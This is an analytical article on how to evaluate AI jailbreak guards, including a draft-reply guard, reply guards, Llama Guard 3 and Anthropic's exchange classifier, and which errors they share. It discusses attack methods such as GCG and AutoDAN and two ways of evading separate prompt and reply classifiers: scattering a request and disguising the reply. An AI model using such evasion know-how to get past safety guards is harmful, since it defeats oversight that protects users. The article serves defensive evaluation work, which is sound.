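The same two tests can call for different rules in different places. Pokharel and colleagues compared a hospital where 20% of patients had COVID-19 with a border post where 0.05% of travellers did, using a rapid test and a laboratory PCR test with independent errors. These are the results per 100,000 people (the border figures follow from the same sensitivities and specificities):

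| | Hospital: infections missed | Hospital: false alarms | Border: infections missed | Border: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCR test alone | 2,000 | 1,600 | 5 | 1,999 |
| Either-positive rule | 600 | 3,952 | 2 | 4,938 |
| Both-positive rule | 7,400 | 48 | 19 | 60 |

In the hospital, the both-positive rule misses 5,400 more infections than the PCR test alone and avoids 1,552 false alarms, or more than three additional missed patients for each false alarm avoided. At the border, it misses about 14 more infections and avoids 1,939 false alarms, or roughly 140 false alarms avoided for each additional missed traveller.

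## A prompt guard that reads draft replies

HIV programmes add tests to get rid of false alarms, whereas Cai and colleagues wanted to catch jailbreaks that a prompt-only guard misses, without waiting for the target model to answer. Their draft guard, presented in May 2026, catches more of them, but the gain depends heavily on how the attacker made the jailbreak. Their comparison with a reply guard is probably biased against the reply guard.

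### How the draft guard reaches a verdict

The draft guard handles a prompt in four steps:

1. A draft model writes 20 replies to the prompt. The two draft models tested in this role, OPT-125M and SmolLM-135M, have 125 and 135 million parameters.
2. LlamaGuard 2, which has 8 billion parameters, reads the prompt together with each draft and labels each pair safe or unsafe. If the draft model refuses to answer, the refusal also counts as a warning sign.
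3. The system works out the share of drafts with a warning. If the share is above 0.15, it blocks the prompt and sends the user a refusal.
4. Otherwise the target model answers, and no guard checks its reply.

With 20 drafts, three warnings make exactly 0.15, so it takes four to block a prompt.

The drafts don't have to be good, because the user never sees them. Cai and colleagues describe a jailbreak about a bot that posts hate speech. The 70-billion-parameter target model replied with abuse, while OPT-125M rambled about how often "this thing" would try to kill its writer. OPT-125M's draft counted as unsafe even though nobody could use it to build anything.

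Weak safety training is an advantage in a draft model, because if the model answers nearly everything, its replies will reveal what a harmful prompt is asking for. Such models are easy to find. Yi, Cong and colleagues, in *Beyond the Tip of Efficiency*, tested 13 small language models against jailbreaks and found most of them quite susceptible. *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (2025) instead uses a small model that is safe, and estimates jailbreak risk from how closely that model and a larger one agree on the next words.

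### How often jailbreaks transfer to small models

Cai and colleagues started with 50 harmful requests from a published collection, covering subjects such as hacking, violence, fraud and misinformation. They used three automated attack methods, GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR, to turn these into about 30,000 jailbreak prompts aimed at Llama-3-70B, Qwen1.5-72B and Phi-3-medium. Six small models, the largest with a billion parameters, then wrote about 4.2 million replies to these prompts. All the prompts are versions of the same 50 requests, three of which ask for help hacking government databases, so the evidence is less varied than it would be with 30,000 unrelated prompts.

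The transfer rate depended mostly on the attack method and the small model. GCG prompts written for Phi-3-medium or Llama-3-70B transferred well to OPT-125M and SmolLM-135M, with rates as high as 0.88, but much less well to the newer SmolLM2 models. The highest rate for AutoDAN was 0.53 and most were below 0.2, with almost no transfer for some prompts written for Phi-3-medium. Cai and colleagues suggest that AutoDAN tailors its prompts more closely to the model under attack.

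Transfer rates also varied with the subject of the request. They often exceeded 0.6 for hacking, violence, theft and misinformation, and were generally lower for cyberbullying, illegal drugs and fraud. Even within one subject, they varied widely with the target model. Prompts about violence written for Llama-3-70B or Phi-3-medium transferred to the two smallest models at rates of 0.70 to 0.90, but those written for Qwen1.5-72B often transferred at rates below 0.20.

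These rates are hard to interpret because the paper defines them in two ways. Its formula counts a transfer only when a classifier finds both the target's reply and the small model's reply harmful, so the rate can't exceed the share of prompts that worked on the target. An appendix instead describes the rate as the share of successful jailbreaks that also work on the small model. If the formula is right, a rate of 0.2 could mean that the small model usually gave a harmless reply or that the target usually refused.

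Transfer may not be the only reason small models give harmful replies. According to *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025), a jailbreak is more likely to work on another model if the jailbreak is stronger and if the two models represent text in similar ways. A model with 125 million parameters is unlikely to represent text the way one with 70 billion does. The smaller model may answer the harmful request because it has learned little about refusing, regardless of the trick the attacker added. One of Cai and colleagues' results supports this explanation. The transfer rate of GCG prompts was high throughout the attack's search for a working prompt and did not rise as the search went on.

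Among larger models, one model's reply is a poor guide to another's. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, gave the same 6,000 prompts to seven models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. At least one model gave a harmful reply to 509 of the prompts, but all seven did so for only 18. For 159 prompts, exactly one model failed. Models from the same family shared more failures, which fits the idea that similarity helps transfer. (Most of these prompts were ordinary requests, plain harmful ones or attempts to slip in new instructions, so they differ from the jailbreaks that GCG and AutoDAN produce.)

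The draft guard can work as long as the small model produces more flagged drafts for harmful prompts than for harmless ones, even if it doesn't predict the target's reply. Cai and colleagues checked this with 20 drafts per prompt, comparing GCG jailbreaks with ordinary instructions. LlamaGuard 2 flagged almost no drafts for the ordinary instructions. For the jailbreaks, it flagged anywhere from none to all of a prompt's drafts. This limits the design, because no threshold can catch a jailbreak if the guard flags none of its drafts. With Llama-3-70B as the target and SmolLM-135M as the draft model, a noticeable group of jailbreaks had a flagged share at or near zero.

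### How many fewer jailbreaks get through

The main measure in the paper is the defense failure rate:

defense failure rate = jailbreak prompts that the guard clears ÷ all jailbreak prompts

This is the miss rate, with every jailbreak prompt counted as a case. Cai and colleagues compared the draft guard with LlamaGuard 2 reading the prompt alone and with LlamaGuard 2 reading the target's actual reply, so the classifier was the same in all three. These are the average reductions in the miss rate:

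| Draft model | Compared with the prompt-only guard | Compared with the reply guard |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 32.37% | 17.38% |
| SmolLM-135M | 28.96% | 13.88% |

The 32.37% reduction, which the paper's summary rounds to 32.4%, is the average of two very different results. With OPT-125M, the reduction was 57% for GCG prompts and 7.74% for AutoDAN prompts. The average is exactly halfway between these two figures, so it excludes PAIR, the third attack method. The gap between GCG and AutoDAN matches their transfer rates, as one would expect if harmful drafts are what helps the guard. The 7.74% figure is the relevant one for an operator who mostly faces attacks like AutoDAN.

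The standard deviation of the reduction was 32.92%, slightly more than the average reduction. If this is the spread across the six combinations of two attacks and three targets, then the difference between GCG and AutoDAN explains at most about two thirds of the variance, and differences between targets explain the rest.

The comparison with the reply guard varied even more, with an average of 17.38% and a standard deviation of 44.65%. Six numbers that average 17.38 cannot have a standard deviation above 42.6 unless at least one is negative. So if these figures cover the same six combinations, the draft guard missed more jailbreaks than the reply guard in at least one of them. This must have happened with Qwen1.5-72B or Phi-3-medium, because Cai and colleagues report that the draft guard did better against every attack on Llama-3-70B.

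PerplexityGuard, a much simpler filter, blocks prompts to which a language model assigns low probability. It sometimes had a lower miss rate than either of the other guards, but it also blocked 12% of harmless prompts.

### Relative reductions or percentage points

A reduction of 57% could mean that the draft guard removed 57% of the misses, or that the miss rate fell by 57 percentage points, for example from 80% to 23%. The paper doesn't give a formula for the reductions, and the available clues conflict.

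The time savings in the paper are relative. Cai and colleagues describe a fall from 101.6 seconds to under one second as a 99% reduction, and they use the same wording for the miss rates.

If the averages in the table are percentage points, the gap between the two draft models must be the same whichever guard they are compared with, because the baseline cancels out. The gaps are 3.41 and 3.50. If the averages were relative reductions, there would be no particular reason for the gaps to be so close. But rounding can explain a difference of only 0.02, not 0.09, so the figures don't quite fit percentage points either.

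The published numbers therefore do not settle the question. It matters most for AutoDAN. The only miss rate for the prompt-only guard that the text gives is 28.4%, for AutoDAN prompts aimed at Llama-3-70B. Applying the average AutoDAN reduction to that figure gives quite different results:

| Meaning of 7.74% | Miss rate with drafts | Share of the prompt-only guard's misses removed |
|---|---|---|
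| Relative reduction | 26.2% | 8% |
| Percentage points | 20.7% | 27% |

The draft guard removed at least 57% of the prompt-only guard's misses on GCG prompts, whether the 57% is a relative reduction or a drop in percentage points. If it is a drop in percentage points, the prompt-only guard must have missed at least 57% of GCG prompts on average. The reduction is a net figure, since the draft guard may also miss some prompts that the prompt-only guard catches.

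### Why more drafts change little

Cai and colleagues tried using from 5 to 35 drafts and found that the miss rate hardly changed, except when a single flagged draft was enough to block the prompt (a threshold of zero). Under that rule, using more drafts caught more jailbreaks but also blocked more harmless prompts.

This follows partly from the way the rule works. Suppose that LlamaGuard 2 flags 1% of the drafts for a certain harmless prompt, 10% of the drafts for one jailbreak and 30% of the drafts for another. If the verdicts on a prompt's drafts are independent of one another, the chance of a block is:

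| | 5 drafts | 20 drafts | 35 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Any flagged draft blocks the prompt** | | | |
| Harmless prompt, 1% flagged | 5% | 18% | 30% |
| Jailbreak, 10% flagged | 41% | 88% | 97% |
| Jailbreak, 30% flagged | 83% | over 99% | over 99% |
| **More than 15% must be flagged** | | | |
| Harmless prompt, 1% flagged | 5% | under 1% | under 1% |
| Jailbreak, 10% flagged | 41% | 13% | 13% |
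| Jailbreak, 30% flagged | 83% | 89% | 97% |

Under the any-draft rule, each extra draft is another chance to block the prompt. With a threshold of 0.15, extra drafts only give a more exact measurement of the share that the guard would flag in the long run. A jailbreak with a long-run share of 10% usually gets through with 20 drafts, and another 15 do nothing to stop it. (With five drafts the two rules are identical, because one flagged draft is already 20%.)

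In practice the verdicts are not independent, which makes extra drafts even less useful. The same small model writes every draft for a given prompt, so if one draft misinterprets a disguised request, the other 19 probably will too. The same guard also reads all 20 drafts next to the original prompt, which may have caused the guard's error before it saw any draft. Repeating a stool test has a similar limit, because the test cannot find a tumour that doesn't bleed.

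The way the system generates drafts probably adds to the overlap. It combines some random sampling with beam search, which keeps the most likely continuations of a text at each step, and these often differ by only a few words. If all 20 drafts always got the same verdict, they would work no better than one draft, whatever the threshold. The any-draft rule caught more jailbreaks as the number of drafts grew, so the verdicts on Cai and colleagues' drafts must have differed at least some of the time.

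They also found that using more drafts barely raised the transfer rate. This is weak evidence about whether the drafts overlap, because the rate is an average over the drafts, and we wouldn't expect an average to rise just because it includes more of them.

The threshold had a much larger effect. Lowering it reduced the miss rate, but raising it above about 0.5 made little difference. Cai and colleagues present their main results at 0.15 and don't mention using a separate set of prompts to choose that value. If they chose it after seeing these results, the gain would probably be somewhat smaller on new prompts. Operators could perhaps save money by using fewer drafts, since five did about as well as 20.

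### Which prompts count as misses

On average, the reply guard missed more jailbreaks than the draft guard, even though it should have an advantage because it reads what the target model actually wrote. Cai and colleagues favour the explanation that 20 drafts reveal more about a prompt than one reply does. Another possible explanation is that their measure penalises the reply guard for correct judgements.

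Suppose 100 jailbreak prompts reach a target model, which answers 60 and refuses 40. A reply guard flags 54 of the 60 harmful answers and correctly clears the 40 refusals, which are safe. Only six harmful answers reach users, but the guard's miss rate is 46% if every cleared jailbreak prompt counts as a miss.

Cai and colleagues appear to count this way. Their formula divides by all jailbreak prompts and has no term for whether the target complied. They also turned off the setting that makes GCG and AutoDAN stop once an attack succeeds, to collect the prompts from every round, and many of the early ones presumably failed. At least some of these seem to be in the results. The reported detection rate of 71.6% is not a multiple of 2%, as it would have to be with only one prompt for each of the 50 requests.

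Refusals also help the draft guard, because the system treats a refusal by the draft model as a sign of a harmful prompt. The paper describes no such rule for the reply guard, so a refusal by the target would normally lead to a safe verdict and count as a miss.

*SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports both measures, which shows how large this effect can be. Its target model was Llama-3-8B, which is related to one of Cai and colleagues' targets but smaller.

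| | GCG prompts cleared | GCG attacks that succeeded | AutoDAN prompts cleared | AutoDAN attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | all | 13% | all | 2% |
| Llama Guard, prompt only | 38% | 10% | 47% | 2% |
| Llama Guard, with the reply | 96% | 9% | 99% | 2% |
| WildGuard, prompt only | 2% | 2% | 2% | 0% |
| GuardReasoner, prompt only | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |

Llama Guard cleared far more attack prompts when it read the reply, but about as many attacks succeeded either way. The target had refused most of the prompts, so a reply guard had little to catch. Even so, Llama Guard wasn't a good reply guard. GCG attacks succeeded against the target on 13 of every 100 prompts, and Llama Guard let 9 of those 13 through.

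The more often a target refuses, the worse this way of counting makes the reply guard look. If Llama-3-70B refuses as often as the smaller model in its family, that could explain why the draft guard beat the reply guard against every attack on that model. The 17.38% is therefore weak evidence that drafts are more informative than real replies. A proper test would count only the prompts that drew a harmful answer from the target.

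The comparison with the prompt-only guard doesn't have this problem, because both guards receive the same prompts and neither sees the target's reply. Some of the extra blocks still don't improve safety, since the target would have refused those prompts anyway.

The prompt-only comparison depends on the choice of LlamaGuard 2. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, WildGuard and GuardReasoner let through at most 2% of GCG and AutoDAN prompts without reading any reply. If they did as well on Cai and colleagues' prompts, there would be almost no misses left for drafts to prevent. But both guards had trouble with other attacks. GuardReasoner let through 36% of the prompts from an attack called DrAttack and 73% of those from ActorAttack, which spreads a request over several messages. Attacks like these would better test whether drafts help a strong guard.

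Cai and colleagues also argue that an attacker who knows about the draft model would find it hard to evade, but they did not test this.

### False alarms on harmless prompts

A guard can lower its miss rate simply by blocking more of everything, so its specificity matters too. Cai and colleagues report that the draft guard and the prompt-only guard both had a specificity of 0.98. The reply guard's was also 0.98, except with Phi-3-medium, where it was 0.99. On these figures, the draft guard caught the extra jailbreaks without raising more false alarms.

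An appendix to the paper casts some doubt on this. There, accuracy on harmless prompts rises with the threshold and reaches 95% at 0.20. But the main results use a stricter threshold of 0.15, at which the system blocks every harmless prompt it would block at 0.20. Accuracy therefore can't be 98% at 0.15 if it is only 95% at 0.20.

A different number of drafts is unlikely to explain the discrepancy, because the appendix also reports that the number affects accuracy only when the threshold is zero. Perhaps "reaches 95%" just means that accuracy is at least 95% by that point. Otherwise one of the two figures is wrong, or the 98% comes from another setting.

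The difference would matter in use, because a guard with a specificity of 0.95 blocks two and a half times as many harmless prompts as one with 0.98. The lower figure would also weaken the case for showing the guard drafts, because a prompt-only guard can usually catch more jailbreaks too if its operator accepts more false alarms. The fair comparison is between guards with the same specificity.

The harmless prompts were also easy. They came from collections of everyday instructions that test writing, reasoning and general knowledge, and any guard would probably flag few of them. People also ask harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on their computer or which household chemicals they should never mix. A small model might give an alarming answer to such a question or refuse it, and the draft guard counts both as warnings. Its specificity could be 0.98 on recipes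 and essays but much lower on these questions.

Collections such as XSTest and OR-Bench contain harmless prompts that look dangerous. Zhang and colleagues tested their prompt-only guard, SelfGrader, on four collections, including OR-Bench, and it wrongly blocked 1.9% of the harmless prompts. It let through 2% of GCG attack prompts and no AutoDAN prompts. Nobody has published a test of how often the draft guard wrongly blocks harmless prompts that look dangerous.

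### Time and computing cost

The draft guard's clearest advantage over a reply guard is speed. These are the times that Cai and colleagues measured for blocking a jailbreak:

| Guard | Time to block a jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Prompt-only guard | 0.3 to 0.4 seconds |
| Draft guard | 0.4 to 1.4 seconds |
| Reply guard, Phi-3-medium as target | up to 8.8 seconds |
| Reply guard, Qwen1.5-72B as target | over 334 seconds |

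On average, the draft guard with OPT-125M took 95.43% less time than the reply guard, and 97.07% less for Llama-3-70B. These averages include only jailbreaks that the guard caught.

The largest savings depend heavily on slow target models. Replies were limited to 1,024 tokens (the word fragments a language model writes), so 334 seconds works out to about three tokens per second. All the models ran on a single graphics processor. A commercial service answers much faster, so the saving in seconds would be much smaller.

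A reply guard also doesn't have to wait for the end of the reply. Mishra and colleagues trained five classifiers on complete replies and tested them on only the beginnings. On a measure of how well they separate harmful replies from safe ones, the classifiers scored about 85% to 95% as high with the first 30% of a reply as with the whole reply. Stopping Phi-3-medium a third of the way through would cut the reply guard's time from 8.8 seconds to about 3, which is close to the draft guard's slowest times. With Llama-3-70B, the time for AutoDAN prompts would fall from 101.6 seconds to about 34, still much longer than the draft guard takes. Mishra and colleagues did not run such a system from start to finish, and they note that an attacker could get the model to open with harmless text.

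The comparison is different for harmless prompts, because the target model has to write its reply anyway and the drafts add to the wait. Cai and colleagues put the added delay at 0.59%, or 0.6 seconds for a reply that takes 101.6 seconds. For a reply that takes 8.8 seconds, the same 0.6 seconds would be a delay of about 7%, and it would come before the user sees the first word.

The time also understates the amount of computation. The draft models are tiny, but LlamaGuard 2 is about 60 times as large and has to judge 20 drafts for each prompt. Processing many drafts at once saves time, but the operator still pays for the computation. If one prompt in 1,000 is a jailbreak, 999 of every 1,000 sets of drafts are for harmless prompts.

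Some of that work might be reusable. In speculative decoding, a common way to speed up language models, a small model proposes the next few words and the large model accepts or rejects them. Cai and colleagues suggest that a prompt guard could read these drafts too, but leave this to future work. *SafeSpec* describes a system that already combines speculative decoding with a safety check. A small safety classifier added to the large model checks the proposed words while the large model decides whether to accept them. This removes the need for a separate guard, but the large model has to start running before anything can be blocked.

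## Guards that read the real reply as well as the prompt

In place of the target model's own replies, Cai and colleagues' draft guard uses replies that take little compute to generate. A guard that sees the target model's real reply can use it in two ways. It can check the prompt and the reply separately and block if either check finds harm (the either-positive rule), or it can use one classifier to read both together and give a single verdict.

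### Separate checks on the prompt and the reply

Meta measured the effect of separate checks when it released its Llama 3 models in 2024. Its guard, Llama Guard 3, is a retrained Llama model with 8 billion parameters. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports how the guard changed the largest Llama 3 model's rates of violations (harmful replies that reach the user) and false refusals of harmless requests. It gives separate results for checking the prompt alone, the reply alone and both.

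Those three results are enough to calculate how far the checks' misses overlap. Let a be the share of violations left by the prompt check, b the share left by the reply check, and c the share left when both are running, which is the joint miss rate. Independent checks would leave a × b, so:

phi = (c − ab) ÷ √[a(1 − a) × b(1 − b)]

In English, the prompt check removed 76% of violations, the reply check 75%, and the two together 86%. So a is 0.24, b is 0.25 and c is 0.14. Independent checks would have left 0.06, and phi is 0.08 ÷ 0.185, or 0.43. The same calculation for all eight languages gives:

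| | Left by prompt check | Left by reply check | Left by both, if independent | Left by both, measured | Phi | Share of prompt check's misses that the reply check caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 24% | 25% | 6% | 14% | 0.43 | 42% |
| French | 62% | 55% | 34% | 41% | 0.29 | 34% |
| German | 43% | 40% | 17% | 23% | 0.24 | 47% |
| Hindi | 46% | 46% | 21% | 29% | 0.32 | 37% |
| Italian | 66% | 66% | 44% | 52% | 0.38 | 21% |
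| Portuguese | 49% | 43% | 21% | 35% | 0.56 | 29% |
| Spanish | 59% | 50% | 30% | 40% | 0.43 | 32% |
| Thai | 57% | 61% | 35% | 49% | 0.59 | 14% |

Phi averages about 0.4, close to the figure for the HPV test and the smear at Kaiser. In every language, the reply check caught a smaller share of the violations the prompt check had missed than of all violations. In Thai, the shares were 14% and 39%.

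These figures count only harmful replies, so a refusal by the target model is not a miss, whereas Cai and colleagues' comparison apparently counted it as one. The figures' main weakness is that they are imprecise. The published percentages are whole numbers, so phi for English could be anywhere from 0.39 to 0.48, and they may also be based on few violations.

The results by type of harm, for English prompts, show where the overlap comes from:

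| | Removed by prompt check | Removed by reply check | Removed by both | Share of prompt check's misses that the reply check caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 36% | 82% | 91% | 86% |
| Violent crimes | 67% | 53% | 80% | about 40% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 62% | 31% | 62% | 0% |
| Specialised advice | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0% |

(The percentages for hate are what 4, 9 and 10 out of 11 would give, so some rows may include only about a dozen violations.)

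For specialised advice, such as medical or legal questions, the two checks missed exactly the same cases. For hate, the reply check found most of what the prompt check had missed. Both checks removed every violation about elections and sexual content. This pattern of easy and hard cases makes two tests' misses overlap. The same retrained model also ran both checks, so if it was poorly trained to recognise harmful medical advice, showing it the reply as well as the prompt would not fix that.

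The reply check caused far fewer false refusals than the prompt check. In English, the prompt check raised the false refusal rate by 95%, the reply check raised it by 25%, and the two together raised it by 102%. If the two checks had wrongly blocked entirely different requests, the combined increase would have been 120%. So 18 of the reply check's 25 points came from requests that the prompt check also blocked.

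If an operator already checks prompts, adding a reply check cuts the remaining violations from 24% to 14% of the original number and raises false refusals by only about 4%. Adding a prompt check to a reply check cuts violations by about as much, from 25% to 14%, but raises false refusals by 62%.

In other tests of guards, checking prompts also caused more false alarms. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) tested Llama Guard 3 on borderline requests about computer security. The guard wrongly refused 2% of them when it checked only replies and 10% when it checked prompts too. *PGuard* (2026) describes a newer guard whose versions blocked 3.7% to 5.1% of harmless text prompts and 2.3% to 2.8% of harmless replies. One reason may be that a prompt can sound dangerous and still have a harmless answer. The Llama 3 developers also found that prompts were much harder than replies for people and language models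 to label when they prepared Llama Guard 3's training data.

### When the reply check adds little

A newer comparison found much smaller gains. Chang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *GuardrailAgent*, tested three guards that check the prompt and then the reply, using more than 1,400 jailbreak prompts. The targets were three older models with weak safety training. The table gives the share of jailbreak prompts that each guard detected, first from the prompt alone and then from the prompt or the reply:

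| | ChatGLM3-6B | Vicuna-7B | GPT-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 39.5%, then 39.6% | 38.3%, then 38.3% | 33.2%, then 33.2% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 67.6%, then 72.0% | 68.3%, then 73.1% | 69.4%, then 69.1% |
| GuardrailAgent | 93.1%, then 93.9% | 90.9%, then 93.1% | 92.0%, then 94.0% |

For Llama Guard 4, the reply check caught about 14% of the prompt check's misses on ChatGLM3-6B and 15% on Vicuna-7B. For GuardrailAgent, the system that Chang and colleagues built, the share ranged from 12% to 25%. OpenAI Moderation gained almost nothing. (Llama Guard 4's fall on GPT-3.5-turbo is impossible under a true either-positive rule, so the two figures may come from separate runs, and differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.)

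These shares include prompts that the target refused, where the reply contained no harm to detect. Chang and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on ChatGLM3-6B with only the jailbreaks that had drawn an unsafe reply:

| | Missed by the prompt check | Share of those misses that the reply check caught | Detected by either check |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 56.2% | 3.1% | 45.5% |
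| Llama Guard 4 | 40.8% | 13.7% | 64.8% |
| GuardrailAgent | 13.7% | 15.9% | 88.5% |

The gains are still small, so refusals do not explain their size. These figures do not show whether the reply checks are weak in general or do badly mainly on the cases that the prompt checks miss. To calculate phi, we would need to know how many of all the unsafe replies each reply check flags, including replies to prompts that the guard already blocked.

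GuardrailAgent's two checks share a weakness. GuardrailAgent compares each prompt with about 2,400 known jailbreak prompts and summaries of 30 research papers on jailbreaks, and it compares each reply with about 900 known harmful replies. All the stored replies come from a collection that also supplied some of the stored prompts. A new attack unlike anything stored for one check may well be unlike anything stored for the other, so both could miss it.

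Chang and colleagues report detection rates by attack only for the prompt and reply checks combined, so readers cannot calculate how much the reply check adds against each attack. The combined rates show that the guards fail on different attacks. Against two attacks that encode the request, OpenAI Moderation never flagged the prompt or the reply, while Llama Guard 4 detected every case of one and 96.7% of the other. Llama Guard 4 missed 51% of the prompts built on a well-known role-play template, and GuardrailAgent caught them all. Pairing guards from different developers might therefore catch more than having one guard read both the prompt and the reply.

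A reply check can also improve the prompt check over time. When GuardrailAgent's reply check catches a jailbreak that its prompt check missed, the system adds that prompt to its library. Starting with an empty library and no outside material, the prompt check's detection rate rose from 3.3% to 80.0% after about 90 jailbreak prompts. This worked best for attacks that reuse a template, because later prompts closely resembled the stored ones.

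### Anthropic's exchange classifier

Anthropic's earlier safeguard also used two separate classifiers, one that read the prompt and another that read the reply without seeing the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues found two ways past it. An attacker could scatter a harmful request through harmless material, so that no part of the prompt looked dangerous. An attacker could also get the model to disguise its reply so that it made sense only to someone who had read the prompt.

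Both methods exploit the fact that the prompt and the reply are judged separately. A disguised reply looks harmless by itself, and the prompt that explains the disguise may look harmless too. In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues described a replacement for the separate guards, called an exchange classifier. It judges the prompt first, then keeps judging the reply in the context of that prompt as the target model writes it. A scattered request often becomes recognisable once the model starts to put the pieces together, and a code word is easier to spot next to the instruction that introduced it.

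To compare the systems, Anthropic offered bounties to outside testers, known as red-teamers, for getting past them. Each tester had to find one method that would draw detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A method counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the eight, with answers at least half as detailed as those of an unguarded model. Language models did the grading. The researchers set both systems to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chats, so neither could do better simply by refusing more. They tested two later systems built on exchange classifiers in much the same way:

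| | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts | Refusals on live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

The exchange classifier had about half as many vulnerabilities per attempt as the separate classifiers, and it refused about half as much live traffic. But two vulnerabilities are too few to establish on their own that it is more robust. If the two systems were equally robust, a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would occur about one time in four. The 95% interval for the ratio of the separate classifiers' vulnerability rate to the exchange classifier's runs from about 0.5 to 19.

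Testers also took longer to beat the exchange classifier. They found four methods that worked on all eight questions against the separate classifiers, after 27 hours on average, but only one against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. Adding the two later systems gives 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, which is stronger evidence. However, those systems used newer classifiers, and the testers faced some different questions and a different bounty scheme.

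Even if the improvement is real, context may not fully explain it. The exchange classifier was a larger model than the old reply classifier, and it cost about 50% more to run than the old pair. The two systems also guarded different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4, although Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this mattered much. A cleaner test would give the same classifier the replies with and without their prompts.

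The final system adds a check that uses different evidence. A probe, which is a very simple classifier, reads the target model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing the text. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. Averaging the probe's score with the classifier's also stopped more attacks than averaging two separate classifiers' scores, even though the two classifiers took more compute to run. The researchers chose the weights for each average on the same data they used to test it, which may make the results look better than they are, but equal weights did almost as well.

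### One guard with and without the reply

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *FreoStream*, come closer to a clean test of what a real reply adds. They ran two small guards, Qwen3Guard and YuFeng-XGuard, on the prompt alone and then on the prompt with the full reply. They used four kinds of jailbreak and four collections of harmless requests that sound dangerous. These are the averages:

| | Attacks that succeeded, prompt only | Attacks that succeeded, with reply | Harmless requests refused, prompt only | Harmless requests refused, with reply |
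|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, guarding GPT-4o | 55.7% | 30.3% | 26.2% | 17.1% |
| Qwen3Guard, guarding DeepSeek-R1 | 60.7% | 16.3% | 22.1% | 15.7% |
| YuFeng-XGuard, guarding GPT-4o | 24.6% | 22.1% | 17.1% | 10.6% |
| YuFeng-XGuard, guarding DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5% | 11.7% | 10.6% | 12.9% |

In all four rows, fewer attacks succeeded, and in three the guard also refused fewer harmless requests. Separate checks under the either-positive rule could not do both, because a second check can only add blocks. A guard that reads the prompt and reply together can also change its verdict from unsafe to safe, for example when an alarming question gets a sensible answer.

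The same freedom can let an attack through. In 3 of the 16 combinations of guard, target and attack, more attacks succeeded once the guard could read the reply. The largest rise in attack success was from 16.9% to 25.3%, for YuFeng-XGuard guarding GPT-4o. Apparently, an innocent-looking reply can lead a guard to pass a prompt it would have correctly flagged.

The gain also varied by guard. Reading the reply stopped nearly half of the attacks that got past Qwen3Guard on GPT-4o, but only about a tenth of those that got past YuFeng-XGuard. YuFeng-XGuard stopped far more attacks from the prompt alone, so the remaining ones were probably harder to catch.

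### Judging the first ten tokens

A guard may not need the whole reply. Before a language model writes each token, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (2025) used these probabilities for the first few tokens of a reply to detect jailbreaks. Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, trained a larger guard that reads the prompt and, for each of the first ten tokens of the reply, the 50 most likely tokens with their probabilities. The tokens the model did not choose may help show how the reply could continue.

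ProbGuard estimates the chance that the finished reply will be harmful. To train it, Huang and colleagues cut replies off near the beginning and had the model continue each one 16 times. A classifier judged the 16 versions, and ProbGuard learned to predict the fraction that were harmful, which would be 0.25 if 4 of the 16 were. This repeated sampling happens only during training, whereas Cai and colleagues' system writes 20 drafts for every prompt it receives.

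Huang and colleagues tested ProbGuard with six attack methods on 200 harmful requests to Qwen3-8B. Without a guard, 46% of the attacks succeeded. With ProbGuard, 0.75% succeeded, compared with 2.4% for Llama Guard 3 when it judged the same early part of the reply.

Those results do not show how much the ten tokens helped, because ProbGuard also reads the prompt and the comparison has no version that reads the prompt alone. The comparison also leaves out false alarms on harmless prompts, so ProbGuard may have stopped more attacks partly by blocking more prompts overall, including harmless ones. The attack success rates are probably too high both with and without a guard, because GPT-5 judged which replies were harmful, and it called 41% of the safe replies unsafe when Huang and colleagues checked it against labelled examples.

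The probabilities seem to add little. Huang and colleagues trained another version of the guard on the tokens the model actually wrote and compared errors using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted and the estimated risk. For Qwen3-8B on one dataset, the score was 0.0141 with the probabilities, 0.0159 with plain tokens and 0.1151 for the best existing guard. The plain-token version therefore achieved nearly all of the improvement, probably because it was trained to predict a risk instead of a yes or a no. With the other two target models, the probabilities again lowered the Brier score only slightly.

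### Forecasting the rest of the reply

Guards that check a reply while the model is still writing it tend to block it too early. A word such as "overdose" can trigger a block even if the reply is about preventing overdoses. Wang and colleagues built FreoStream to reduce these false alarms. A small guard checks each token, and when it flags one, a second module predicts a summary of the rest of the reply, reasons about it and gives its own verdict. The system stops the reply only if both classify it as unsafe.

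That is the both-positive rule, so the forecast affects errors much as a confirmatory HIV test does. With GPT-4o as the target, adding the forecast step reduced refusals of harmless requests from 28.7% to 7.2%, while the share of attacks that succeeded barely changed, from 12.0% to 12.5%. With DeepSeek-R1, refusals fell from 20.9% to 9.4%, and attack success went from 6.5% to 6.4%. FreoStream stops more attacks than the guard it was built from, but that gain came from a change in how Wang and colleagues trained the token-by-token check.

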